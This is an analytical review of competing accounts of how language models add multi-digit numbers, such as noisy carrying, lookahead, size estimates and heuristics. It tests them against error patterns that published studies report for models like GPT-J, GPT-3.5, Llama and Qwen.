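Baeumel and colleagues use 147+293 as their example of a sum that lookahead gets right. The example works for the first digit but is a poor control for the whole answer. Its units digits, 7 and 3, add to exactly 10, so the potential at the tens column is 1.00, and a noisy carrier could easily answer 430 instead of 440. A better control is 147+285, which has the same units digits as 147+255 and differs only in the tens column.

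The specific wrong answer also matters. If a model adding 147+255 drops the carry from the units but does the rest correctly, the tens digit is 9, nothing carries into the hundreds, and the answer is 392. If it gets only the carry into the hundreds wrong, the answer is 302. The nearest-number rule can also produce 392 when the model's estimate is slightly low, because an estimate of 396 is closer to 392 than to 402. An answer of 302 is therefore more useful than 392 for telling the views apart.

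The 34 per cent figure depends on a noise estimate from sums of three 10-digit numbers, where the first and last digits of the answer did not fit the pattern. In 147+255, the fragile digit is the first digit of the answer. Adding a digit to the front of each operand moves it to the interior, as in 3147+2255=5402, with 3147+2285=5432 as the control. For a model that groups digits in threes from the left, adding three digits would be better, because adding only one would change how every number splits into tokens.

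Noise also varies between models, so the prediction is more about the pattern of errors than their rate. At a noise level of 0.01, the error rate at a potential of 1.02 is 2.3 per cent. A tester would have to try about 130 such sums to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one error.

### Where a size estimate imitates a carry

The reading-off rule turns out to predict nearly the same errors as noisy carrying. Take the hundreds digit. Let s be the true sum, and let A be the part of s/100 that comes from the hundreds column and everything to its left. A is a whole number, and what remains is the carry potential, Φ:

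s/100 = A + Φ

Now suppose the model has an estimate of the total that is off by e, and it reads the hundreds digit from that estimate. Rounding down gives:

(s + e)/100, rounded down = A + (Φ + e/100, rounded down)

The last bracket is the noisy-carry formula with e/100 as the noise, so an error of about 5 in the total has the same effect as noise of 0.05 in the carry. A model that never represents a carry would still make its errors where the potential is close to a whole number, provided it gets the digits to the right from a separate, reliable source. A bathtub-shaped error curve alone is therefore not evidence that a model carries.

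The two mechanisms come apart where the carry would have to take an impossible value. Three sums with the same total, and one control, separate them. The percentages are the predicted share of answers with a hundreds digit that is one too low, for carry noise of 0.05 and a typical error of 5 in the size estimate:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | One-column lookahead | Noisy carry | Read off the size |
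|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147+255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| 151+251 = 402 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| 101+301 = 402 | 0 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 147+285 = 432 | 12 | 1.32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The entry of zero for noisy carrying on 101+301 assumes that the model can't use a carry of −1. The published formula, taken literally, would allow that carry, but the researchers mark their thresholds at 1, 2 and so on, which suggests that they don't intend the formula to apply at 0.

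The two carrying views differ on 151+251. Its tens digits add up to 10 on their own, so a model that looks one column ahead can tell that there is a carry into the hundreds, but the potential is as close to 1 as in 147+255. Under Bie and colleagues' definition, a wrong answer of 302 is a close-carry error for both sums, because the tens column, including any carry, comes to 10 in each. This category is useful for finding carrying errors, but it groups together cases that the two views treat differently.

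The weakness of 101+301 as a test is that both operands have a 0 in the tens place, and a model might find such numbers easier for other reasons. These zeros are unavoidable when there are no carries and the answer is just above a round hundred.

For answers just below a multiple of 100, an example from Bie and colleagues is a suitable control. They note that 199+199=398 has no possible close-carry error, because the middle column adds up to 19. An answer of 498 would require a carry of 2, which adding two numbers never produces. The lookahead example, 256+142, also equals 398, but a mistaken carry into its hundreds column would give 498. A size estimate that drifts above 400 would give 498 for both sums. Because some neurons respond to identical operands, 198+199 and 255+142, which both equal 397, are a safer pair.

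Larger numbers offer another way to distinguish errors in estimating size from errors in carrying, if the error in a size estimate grows with the total. Nobody has measured how the precision of these estimates changes with size in a large model, so this example assumes a typical error of 1 per cent. For 147+285 the error is about 4, far too little to bring 432 below 400. For 3147+2285 it is about 54, and the reading-off rule would get the hundreds digit of 5432 wrong in roughly 38 per cent of cases. Noisy carrying predicts hardly any errors in either sum, because the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.32 in both, unless the longer numbers themselves make the carry much noisier.

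### How errors should accumulate in long sums

Bie and colleagues propose a simpler account of carrying, in which the language model fails at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. In random numbers, about 19 per cent of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 50-digit sum has nine or ten close carries on average. If p is 2 per cent, the model would get a sum with ten close carries right 82 per cent of the time.

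Noisy carrying predicts different error rates for additions with the same column sum. A column sum of 10 covers potentials from 1.00 up to 1.10, and if the noise is 0.05, the error rate falls from 50 to about 2 per cent over that range. For example, the tens column sums to 10 in both 151+251=402 and 154+255=409. The constant-p model predicts equal error rates for these additions, while noisy carrying predicts 34 per cent for the first and under 4 per cent for the second, where the potential is 1.09.

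The view that models use separate pathways for rough size and last digit makes no definite prediction about long sums. In a 50-digit answer, the size pathway can supply the first digits and the last-digit pathway can supply the final one, but neither supplies the digits in between. Explaining long sums would require another mechanism for the middle columns, which might well involve carries.

### What to compare after the first mistake

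When a model writes one digit at a time, only the first wrong digit can be compared with a prediction, because later digits may adapt to the mistake. A lost or invented carry that affects only one digit makes the total off by 1 followed by zeros, such as 10 or 100, but real answers with a carry error may not fit this pattern. In the wrong answer from *The Shape of Addition*, the model wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060, a difference of 101,000. After its first wrong digit, it wrote three zeros instead of 899, apparently adapting to the mistake. Both this study and Bie and colleagues' analysis of carries use the first wrong digit.

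When a model misjudges a carry in adding two numbers, the first wrong digit is off by exactly one. With more than two numbers, this also depends on the noise being small. The off-by-one pattern may not extend to other operations. *The Shape of Addition* found mostly off-by-one errors in sums of three numbers, where the potential can't exceed 3. In multiplication of two 2-digit numbers, the potential can reach 17. *Close enough?* (2026), which tested two small Qwen3.5 models on multiplication, reports a different pattern of errors in the lower columns, especially the tens.

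The views also differ on how easily a model should confuse 9 and 0. *The Shape of Addition* reports that the internal states for these two digits lie far apart, and argues that this makes it hard for a model to slip from one to the other. On a dial with period 10, 9 and 0 are neighbours, so such slips should be easy. However, a model could also avoid them by using the digits it has already written. A column changes from 9 to 0 exactly when it starts to send a carry to the left, and a model that writes from left to right has already written the digit that received the carry. The prediction therefore distinguishes the views only for a model that ignores its own earlier digits.

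### Rules that share a range or a remainder

The measurements that Nikankin and colleagues made on failed sums don't show which wrong answer should win. A simple voting scheme shows what to expect. Suppose that four rules apply to 188+67=255 and that each gives one vote to every number that fits it. If all four work, only 255 gets four votes. If one rule fails, several answers tie:

| Rule that fails | Answers that tie with 255 | Size of the error |
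|---|---|---|
| Between 240 and 270 | 55, 155, 355 and so on | A multiple of 100 |
| Multiple of 5 | 251, 253, 257, 259 | 2 or 4 |
| Odd number | 250 | 5 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 245, 265 | 10 |

The wrong answer still has the properties that the remaining rules enforce. One neuron in Llama3-8B shows how a model could get the hundreds digit wrong but the other digits right. It responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, and the numbers it promotes most strongly include 63, 163, 363 and 963.

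Lost carries could also explain some of these errors. In 188+67, which is 255, losing the carry from the units gives 245, and losing the carry from the tens gives 155. But 250 and 253 have the wrong last digit, which a lost carry can't explain. If errors of 2 or 5 in the last digit were clearly more common than errors of 1 or 3, that would suggest that the model uses remainders. It would not show that the rules are unrelated, because the Clock algorithm also uses remainders on division by 2 and 5.

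The looser prediction, that a wrong answer should leave the same remainder as the right one for some divisor, is nearly useless. Nikankin and colleagues tested neurons for eleven divisors: 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. A randomly chosen wrong answer leaves the same remainder as the right one for at least one of these about 81 per cent of the time. So an investigator has to name the divisor in advance and compare the result with chance.

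The heuristics view also predicts failures tied to particular operands. A neuron may not activate for one number that fits its rule, and some neurons activate only when the first operand is below 50. One test is to compare 188+67 with 168+87. Only the tens digits are swapped, so the two sums have the same total, raw column sums and carry potentials. If a model often fails on one arrangement and rarely on the other, across many such pairs, its errors depend on more than carries.

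The comparison tests whether the columns alone determine the errors. Under both the size view and the heuristics view, they need not, so a difference between arrangements would not prove that the model uses a bag of heuristics. The magnitude pathway also responds to the rough size of each operand, and "near 188 plus near 67" is a different entry from "near 168 plus near 87". A single repeated error would not prove that the model uses heuristics either, because a noisy carrier that always picks the most probable token would also make the same error every time.

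### The predictions side by side

The table uses randomly lost carries as the baseline. An asterisk marks a cell where a view's prediction about whether the error should occur differs from the baseline's. "Rare" means the error requires a size estimate that is off by more than 5. For the three-digit sums, the nearest-number rule still combines the estimate with one exact digit, while the reading-off rule needs the last two digits to be exact.

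| View | 36+59 → 85 | 32+43 → 65 | 40+50 → 80 | 147+255 → 302 | 147+285 → 332 | 151+251 → 302 | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries lost at random | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every carry is equally likely to fail |
| One-column lookahead | No* | No | No | Yes | No* | No* | The model guesses only when the next column's digits add up to 9 |
| Noisy carry | No* | No | No | Yes | No* | Yes | Noise is small, and a carry is never negative |
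| Size and last digit, nearest number | Rare | Rare* | Rare* | No* | No* | No* | The last digit is right, and three-digit estimates are off by much less than 100 |
| Size and last digits, read off | Rare | Rare* | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes | The digits to the right are exact, and the estimate is off by only a few units |
| Heuristics | Possible | Possible* | Possible* | Possible | Possible | Possible | The investigator knows which rules are weak for that sum |

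## Whether the sizes of errors separate the views

If a language model had only a rough idea of a total, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. For 132+238+324+139 = 833, it might write 831 or 834. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, say that models are more likely to write something like 823 or 633. Those answers are further from 833, but each differs from it in only one digit.

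Chance can't explain many errors that are multiples of 10. If a model's errors followed a bell curve centred on the right answer, fewer than one wrong answer in ten would miss by a multiple of 10, however wide the curve. Only every tenth number is a multiple of 10 away from the right answer, and the curve is highest close to the centre.

### Sums of seven numbers

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, which the model writes as a single token in one forward pass. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, far more than if the errors had followed a bell curve. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit. The position matters because a small numerical error, such as 834 for 833, can also leave only one digit wrong.

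In a second task, the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compared rough values should do worst when the units differ, a gap of less than 10, and almost never fail when the hundreds differ, a gap of at least 100. Llama was wrong in 6 per cent of cases when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed.

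Levy and Geva also tested GPT-4o, a closed model, so they could see only its answers. It made too few errors on shorter sums, so they used sums of 15 operands. (The main text gives 20, but the appendix with the results gives 15.) Most of the errors were again multiples of 10. When they made the operands longer instead, GPT-4o was also off by multiples of 100 and 1,000.

Levy and Geva infer that models represent numbers digit by digit and don't calculate with a single overall value. On their reading, the model errs as if it had misread one digit of the input. But miscounted carries would produce the same pattern of errors. The units digits of 15 numbers can add up to as much as 135, so the carry into the tens column can be anything from 0 to 13. A model that carried 6 when it needed to carry 7 would miss by exactly 10 and get the last digit right. Levy and Geva compare their proposal only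 with the idea of a single noisy value, so their error counts don't show whether the model misread a digit, miscounted a carry or misjudged the size of the total.

### Reading digits off a circle

Levy and Geva trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to find out how the models represent numbers. Each probe maps the activity for a number to a point on a circle, and the point's angle gives the value of one digit, with the ten possible values 36 degrees apart. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral. The result for Llama is more surprising because a number such as 375 is given to Llama as one token rather than as separate digits.

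The researchers repeated the test with digits in other bases, and accuracy was usually 20 per cent or less. When they put all 2,000 numbers on one circle, the probe found the right number less than 1 per cent of the time. This last result does not show that the models lack an overall value, because neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 0.18 degrees apart and even a fairly good estimate would rarely give the exact number.

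Other researchers have found a number's overall value in the same kind of activity. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) report in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that models store a number's value along a straight line, and that adding a vector to the activity changes the output. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number's size explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between number representations, while its digit count explains 8 to 15 per cent.

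In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any processing. The probes almost always recovered a number's exact value. They also found that imprecise embeddings account for a large share of models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic. So a model can have both a number's digits and its overall size available, but the probes alone can't show which it uses to add.

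Levy and Geva came closer to answering that with an intervention. They gave Llama prompts of the form "375+0=" and reversed the part of its activity that encodes one digit, which moves the digit halfway round its circle. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model output 325. The model produced the intended number 10 per cent of the time for tens and 15 per cent for units and hundreds. A similar intervention on the straight-line value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

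The digit circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but most attempts failed, and the researchers had to enlarge the reversed component 19 times to get even these results. They also report that about 50 per cent of the answers were "close" to the target and 15 per cent were exact. These figures are hard to reconcile with their definition of "close", which for the units digit would admit only exact answers. They accept that the model may hold other representations of the same number.

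Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, which is stronger evidence of digit-by-digit processing. If only the tens group went wrong, the answer would be off by a multiple of 10.

### Removing the size or the remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested directly how different kinds of damage affect the size of errors. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. Its scores for possible answers were made up of waves, much like those in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark later described. Slow waves raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer. Fast waves, which repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers, raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder.

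The researchers then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. Without the slow waves in its MLPs, the model's accuracy fell to 36 per cent. Its wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100, so the units digit was still right. Without the fast waves in its attention layers, accuracy fell to 78 per cent and the errors were smaller than 6.

They also trained a network of the same design on addition alone, starting from random values instead of a pretrained model. It never developed the fast waves and reached 94 per cent accuracy, and its answers were often off by one. This supports Levy and Geva's premise, because a network that represents only the approximate size of the answer does produce near misses.

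Pretrained models make few such errors. Zhou and colleagues gave five of them sums from the same range, with four worked examples in the prompt for the two open models and none for the closed ones:

| Model | Access | Errors that were a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Open | 93% |
| Phi-2 | Open | 73% |
| PaLM 2 | Closed | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 100% |

The researchers could inspect the two open models, and they found the same fast waves there. Because the closed models make similar errors, the researchers suggest that those models use the waves too. That inference is weak, because lost carries would produce the same pattern of errors. GPT-4 probably makes few mistakes on sums this short, so its 100 per cent may be based on only a few answers.

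### GPT-J's misses of ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5 per cent right. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these numerical errors, 45.7 per cent were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9 per cent were too high by exactly 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry, whose units digits add up to 10 or more, were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. They used a chi-squared test, which estimates whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. If forgotten carries explained the low answers, all of those answers should come from sums with a carry.

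They consider the carrying explanation falsified. A test like this rules out lost carries as the cause of most of the errors, but not as the cause of a few. More than 400 answers were 10 too low, and if nearly all of them had come from sums with a carry, the difference would have been obvious.

The same result counts against one version of the size-and-last-digit view, in which the model takes the tens digit from its estimate of the total. A slightly low estimate would then cause errors mainly on sums ending in 0 or 1. Nine of the ten pairs of units digits that give a final 0 produce a carry, as do eight of the ten that give a final 1. This rule therefore also predicts that answers 10 too low will be more common on sums with a carry, even though the model never computes one. The nearest-number rule predicts no such link, because it fails whenever the estimate is off by more than 5, whatever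 the units digits are.

Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage of the computation, when later layers turn the helix for the sum into scores for possible answers. They found that most of the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the scores raise and lower them in a repeating pattern. The most common period in the model's final scores is 10, so numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

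A simplified calculation shows why 10 is the likeliest miss. Give the helix's four waves equal weight, and let each one contribute the cosine of the angle between a possible answer and the right one:

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
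| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

An answer off by 10 scores almost as well as the right one, and much better than an answer off by 1. Apart from the helix's steady rise, which the table leaves out, only the slowest wave separates 85 from 95, so a little noise in that wave is enough to cause the error.

But the noise could enter earlier than Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose. They placed it in the last stage after ruling out one fault in how the model builds the helix, the lost carry. A helix with the wrong position on its slowest wave would lead to the same answers even if the later layers read it perfectly. They could have tested this by inserting a correct helix into sums that GPT-J gets wrong, but they ran these interventions only on sums it gets right.

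### Even and odd misses in multiplication

Noisy carrying also predicts errors of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, since most of the wrong digits in *The Shape of Addition* were off by one. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day of the University of Bristol ask whether the same formula describes multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. The models had to answer immediately, in at most ten tokens.

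The formula failed for Qwen3.5-2B on products of two 2-digit numbers. The best fit had a noise level of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, which means the curve fits worse than a flat line at the average error rate. This is partly because the noise level sets both the height of the curve and its shape. Averaged over all carry potentials, the formula's error rate is about 0.8 times the noise level, so no setting can describe errors that are frequent but spread evenly. The result rules out this formula for multiplication, but it doesn't show that the model never carries. Accuracy did fall as problems involved more carrying, although problems without carries also tend to have smaller digits, which could make them easier for other reasons.

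Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times. Unexpectedly, in 92.7 per cent of these cases the wrong and right digits were either both odd or both even.

Whichever digit is right, four of the nine wrong digits share its parity (whether it is odd or even), so a model that chose wrong digits at random would preserve parity 44.4 per cent of the time. That is a ratio of 0.8 to 1, far below the observed 12.7 to 1. Because a model might also favour even digits in general, the researchers calculated a second baseline from how often the model writes each digit. For the tens column, this was also close to 44.4 per cent. For the units column, it was much higher, at 79.1 per cent, because three-quarters of the products are even. The model preserved parity in that column 89.8 per cent of the time.

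A carry that is off by one always changes whether the tens digit is odd or even, so it can explain at most 7.3 per cent of the wrong tens digits. Misread operands don't fit either. If the model reads one operand's tens digit as one too high, the tens digit of the product shifts by the other operand's units digit. That shift is even for four of the nine digits from 1 to 9, so the tens digit would stay odd or even no more often than by chance.

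A remainder rule could preserve the parity of the tens digit, but it would have to be more specific than a rule for odd and even products. For 47×58, which equals 2726, the wrong answer 2746 keeps the parity of the tens digit and 2736 doesn't, yet all three numbers are even. Divided by 4, however, 2726 and 2746 leave a remainder of 2, while 2736 leaves 0. If a model gets the last digit and the remainder on division by 4 right, the tens digit must have the right parity. Nikankin and colleagues included 4 among the divisors in their search for remainder neurons. The cluster with period 20 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would supply the same information. Alternatively, Qwen, which writes one digit at a time, may represent the parity of each digit separately.

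Preserved parity would be evidence that a model tracks remainders, but it would be consistent with both the Clock algorithm and a bag of heuristics. Bolton, Tilaye and Day studied only the models' answers and left the search for a mechanism to future work.

The effect is also far from general. In the tens column, Qwen3.5-0.8B preserved parity 69.5 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 67.9 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance level, although they got so few products right that a pattern might have been hard to detect. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern disappeared in the highest columns, where 64 per cent of wrong digits in the ten-thousands and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands were off by one, as faulty carrying would produce.

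### Which accounts survive

The sizes of errors fairly clearly rule out adding with only an approximate total, at least for the pretrained models in these studies, because those models missed mainly by multiples of 10. However, none of the three main views claims that models add this way. The size-and-last-digit view combines an approximate total with an exact last digit, which is enough to turn near misses into errors of 10.

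Three explanations remain possible: the model adds digit by digit but gets carries wrong, it combines a poor estimate of the sum's size with a correct last digit, or it uses a bag of heuristics whose range rules fail. Where these explanations predict that errors will be multiples of 10 equally often, counting more such errors doesn't help to choose between them. The studies of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 provide only counts.

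We can say more about GPT-J, but only because Kantamneni and Tegmark also recorded which sums its errors came from. Lost carries can't be the main cause of its misses of −10. These misses fit well with a size estimate combined with an exact last digit by the nearest-number rule, with the Clock algorithm, and with heuristics whose rules for remainders are more reliable than their rules for ranges. GPT-J dates from 2021 and gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so a more accurate model may fail in a different way.

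## Whether errors fall where carrying is hard

If a model adds by carrying, its errors should be most common where carrying is hardest. Singh and Strouse found that, for GPT-3.5, sums with many carries were no harder than sums with few. Bie and colleagues studied newer closed models and found thousands of wrong answers that look like failed carries. Both results can be true because the number of carries in a sum is a poor measure of how hard the carrying is.

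### Carry counts in GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse used operands of seven to nine digits, so that each one took up exactly three tokens. To analyze errors, they tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 1,300 sums, 100 for each of 13 combinations of operand length and answer length. In 900 of these sums, the answer is as long as the longer operand. In the other 400, a carry out of the leading column makes the answer one digit longer.

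With the usual grouping of digits from the left, GPT-3.5 got more than nine in ten of those 400 sums wrong, always with an error in the fourth digit. All 400 end with a carry into a new column, but that carry can't explain the failures, because the model made only 25 mistakes on the whole set of 1,300 when commas grouped the digits from the right.

The grouping offers a better explanation. In the earlier example, where 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 add up to 118|315|36, the last two digits of the group 315 come from the operands' second groups, but the 3 comes from the last digits of their first groups. The model has to combine digits from two groups of each operand to write this one token, and the digit it gets wrong is the one from the earlier group.

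The model seems to have been guessing that digit. Singh and Strouse used the five most probable tokens that OpenAI's API returned at each step to calculate a lower bound on the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. This bound averaged about 2.06 for the second group of the answer, whether or not the model got the sum right, compared with an entropy of 2.30 for an even choice among ten options. The accuracy of 8.25 per cent is also close to the 10 per cent that guessing one digit would give.

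Several controls suggest that grouping matters. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas in numbers does not fully explain the improvement. Extra spaces, which give the model more tokens to process before it answers, did not help. When the model first copied out the sum with the digits grouped from the right, it did nearly as well as when it received the sum in that form. Writing only the answer with commas helped less.

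The effect also appeared in later models. Grouping digits from the right raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. The gap narrowed in the June version and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

One study plotted GPT-3.5's accuracy against the number of carries in each sum to test whether the model had trouble with carrying. When digits were grouped from the left, it excluded the 400 sums with longer answers, which the model nearly always got wrong. It found no clear trend with either grouping.

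However, a trend would have been hard to detect because GPT-3.5 made few errors. It made 56 mistakes on the 900 remaining sums with grouping from the left, and 25 on the 1,300 with grouping from the right. Singh and Strouse plotted each number of carries for which they had at least 50 sums, and at the lower of these error rates, 50 sums contain about one mistake. The plot could easily have missed a rise in the true error rate from 1 per cent at two carries to 3 per cent at six. They made this plot only for GPT-3.5, and for GPT-4 they checked only the effects of grouping and answer length.

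### Many carries, none of them close

Even a flat line would not show that the model has no trouble with carries. The sum 88,888,888+88,888,888 has eight carries, but every column adds up to 16 or 17, well above the 10 needed to carry. The sum 44,444,444+55,555,555 has no carries, but every column adds up to 9, so slightly overestimating any of them would produce a false carry.

In long random sums, the two properties are almost unrelated. About half of the columns produce a carry. Of those, 19 per cent add up to exactly 10, and 19 per cent of the rest add up to exactly 9. A sum with six carries therefore has about as many close carries as a sum of the same length with two, and a model that failed only at close carries would produce the flat line that Singh and Strouse found.

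GPT-3.5's remaining mistakes look like carrying errors. With digits grouped from the right, 24 of the 25 were off by one, and in all 24 the wrong digit was the last digit of an output token. With digits grouped from the left, 53 of the 56 were off by one, 51 of them in that position. Singh and Strouse conclude that such errors are more likely at token boundaries than inside a token. They don't mention carrying here, but in every token except the final one, the last digit is where a carry from the next token arrives.

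In these cases, the model also split its probability mostly between two answers. The correct token always ranked second, and the entropy was about 0.45, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two options. This is consistent with the model computing everything except whether a carry is coming.

The number of these errors helps to show how many columns beyond a token boundary the model uses to predict a carry. With grouping from the right, each answer has three tokens and so two boundaries that a carry might cross. If the model used only the first column beyond each boundary and guessed when its digits added up to 9, it would guess at one boundary in ten and be wrong half the time, making about 130 errors in 1,300 sums. If it used the whole next group of three digits, it would have to guess only when the two groups added up to 999, which happens at one boundary in a thousand, and it would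 make one or two errors. The actual number was at most 24, so GPT-3.5 apparently used more than one column of the next group but did not use the whole group reliably.

### How Bie and colleagues classify errors

Bie and colleagues had many more errors to work with, because they gave each model 10,000 sums with operands of up to 100 digits. To mark a reply, their program removed commas and took the string of digits closest to the right answer. The marking was lenient, since a reply with several numbers counted as correct if any of them was right.

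For a wrong answer, the program finds the first wrong digit from the left and looks at the column to its right. It records a close-carry error in two cases:

- The digit is one too high, and the column to its right adds up to 9.
- The digit is one too low, and the column to its right adds up to 10.

The digits after the wrong one don't matter. For 11+19=30, for example, any answer from 20 to 29 counts as a close-carry error, because the tens digit is one too low and the units add up to 10.

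The program checks for misalignment before it checks for a close carry, and it first sets aside runaway answers, which are at least 50 per cent longer than the right one. The order makes little difference. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry rule, 8,081 fit only the misalignment rule, and 543 fit both. Together, the two rules cover most of the errors of every model in their table:

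| Developer | Model | Errors that fit either rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |

These totals include more than carrying errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes are close-carry errors, but most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's are misalignments. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest total in the table mainly because it tends to line up the numbers wrongly.

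Bie and colleagues calculated how often a random answer would pass the misalignment test, but they give no such figure for close carries. We can estimate one. If a model lost every carry with the same small probability, 19 per cent of its errors would come from columns that add up to exactly 10. If its errors were off by one at random places and in random directions, about 10 per cent would fit the close-carry rule. More than half of Claude's errors fit it, so they are concentrated where the carry is close. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Claude occasionally loses carries at random, as the main one.

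### Numbers that slip out of line

When GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Gemma misalign the operands, they tend to shift them by one whole token, so the size of the shift depends on how each model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o reads digits in groups of three, and its most common shift is three places. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer in the same way, but Bie and colleagues found that the token count reported by its API rises by one for every three digits, and Claude's most common shift is also three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read single digits and usually slip by one place.

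Group size also affects when GPT-5 makes mistakes. It is more accurate when the operands' length is a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. At other lengths, each operand ends in a token of one or two digits, and Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing long and short tokens makes misalignment more likely. They tested the other models for the same pattern by taking a Fourier transform of the misalignment rate across lengths. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a clear peak at a period of three, but the models that read single digits did not.

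However, the models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help a model align the digits when all the tokens are the same length.

GPT-5's three-digit rhythm is a different effect from GPT-3.5's trouble with the fourth digit, even though both models group digits in the same way. GPT-3.5 failed when the answer was longer than the operands. The sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60 per cent of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three. The fourth-digit problem would therefore lower accuracy at every length and could not by itself produce the rhythm.

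The three views of how models add all assume that the model has lined up the operands correctly, so none of them predicts misalignment. Misalignment errors still make it harder to argue that a good estimate of the total controls the first digits of a long answer. If the second number in 555555+123456 slips three places to the right, the answer is wrong from the first digit, beginning with 555678 instead of 679011. A model with a reliable estimate of the total should not start with a 5. The estimate could also be wrong if the model made it after misaligning the numbers, but then the size pathway depends on how the model handles columns.

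### Rates instead of counts

Bie and colleagues also charted, for each model, how often each size of error occurs next to each column sum. The two combinations that define close-carry errors are much more common than any others. This seems to favour carrying, rather than a size estimate, as the explanation, because only a size estimate could make a digit one too low next to a column that adds up to 0, which produces no carry.

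The trouble is that such columns are rare. A column adds up to 0 only if both digits are 0 and no carry arrives, while there are many ways to make 10. In a long random sum, a carry arrives at about half of the columns, so the frequencies are:

Sum of 0: 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.5%  
Sum of 10: 9/100 × 1/2 + 10/100 × 1/2 = 9.5%

Sums of 10 are therefore 19 times as common as sums of 0, and sums of 9 are likewise 19 times as common as sums of 19. A size estimate could make the digit next to a sum of 19 one too high, but on a chart of error counts, the cells for 0 and 19 would look nearly empty even if the model never used a carry. So testing the size account requires dividing the number of errors by the number of columns where each error could have occurred.

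The columns compared must also be equally close to a threshold. Many columns reach 10 only because a carry arrives at a raw sum of 9, which usually leaves them just over the threshold. The fairest comparison with a sum of 0 is a raw sum of 10 that receives no carry, which occurs in 4.5 per cent of columns. If a model reads each digit off a size estimate, the two error rates should be equal, so 90 errors at the tens would imply about ten at the zeros, whereas a model that carries should make almost none at the zeros. This test repeats the comparison between 41+49 and 40+50 in long sums, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

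The same data could also show what makes a carry hard. One-column lookahead, the rule that Baeumel and colleagues proposed, fails only when the raw sum is 9, as in the tens column of 147+255. Noisy carrying can fail in other close columns too, such as the tens column of 151+251, but less often. For random operands, the share of close-carry errors that should involve a raw sum of 9 works out as follows:

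| Assumption | Share with a raw sum of 9 |
|---|---|
| Every close carry is equally likely to fail | 53% |
| Noisy carrying, noise of 0.05 | 73% |
| Noisy carrying, noise of 0.005 | 97% |
| One-column lookahead | 100% |

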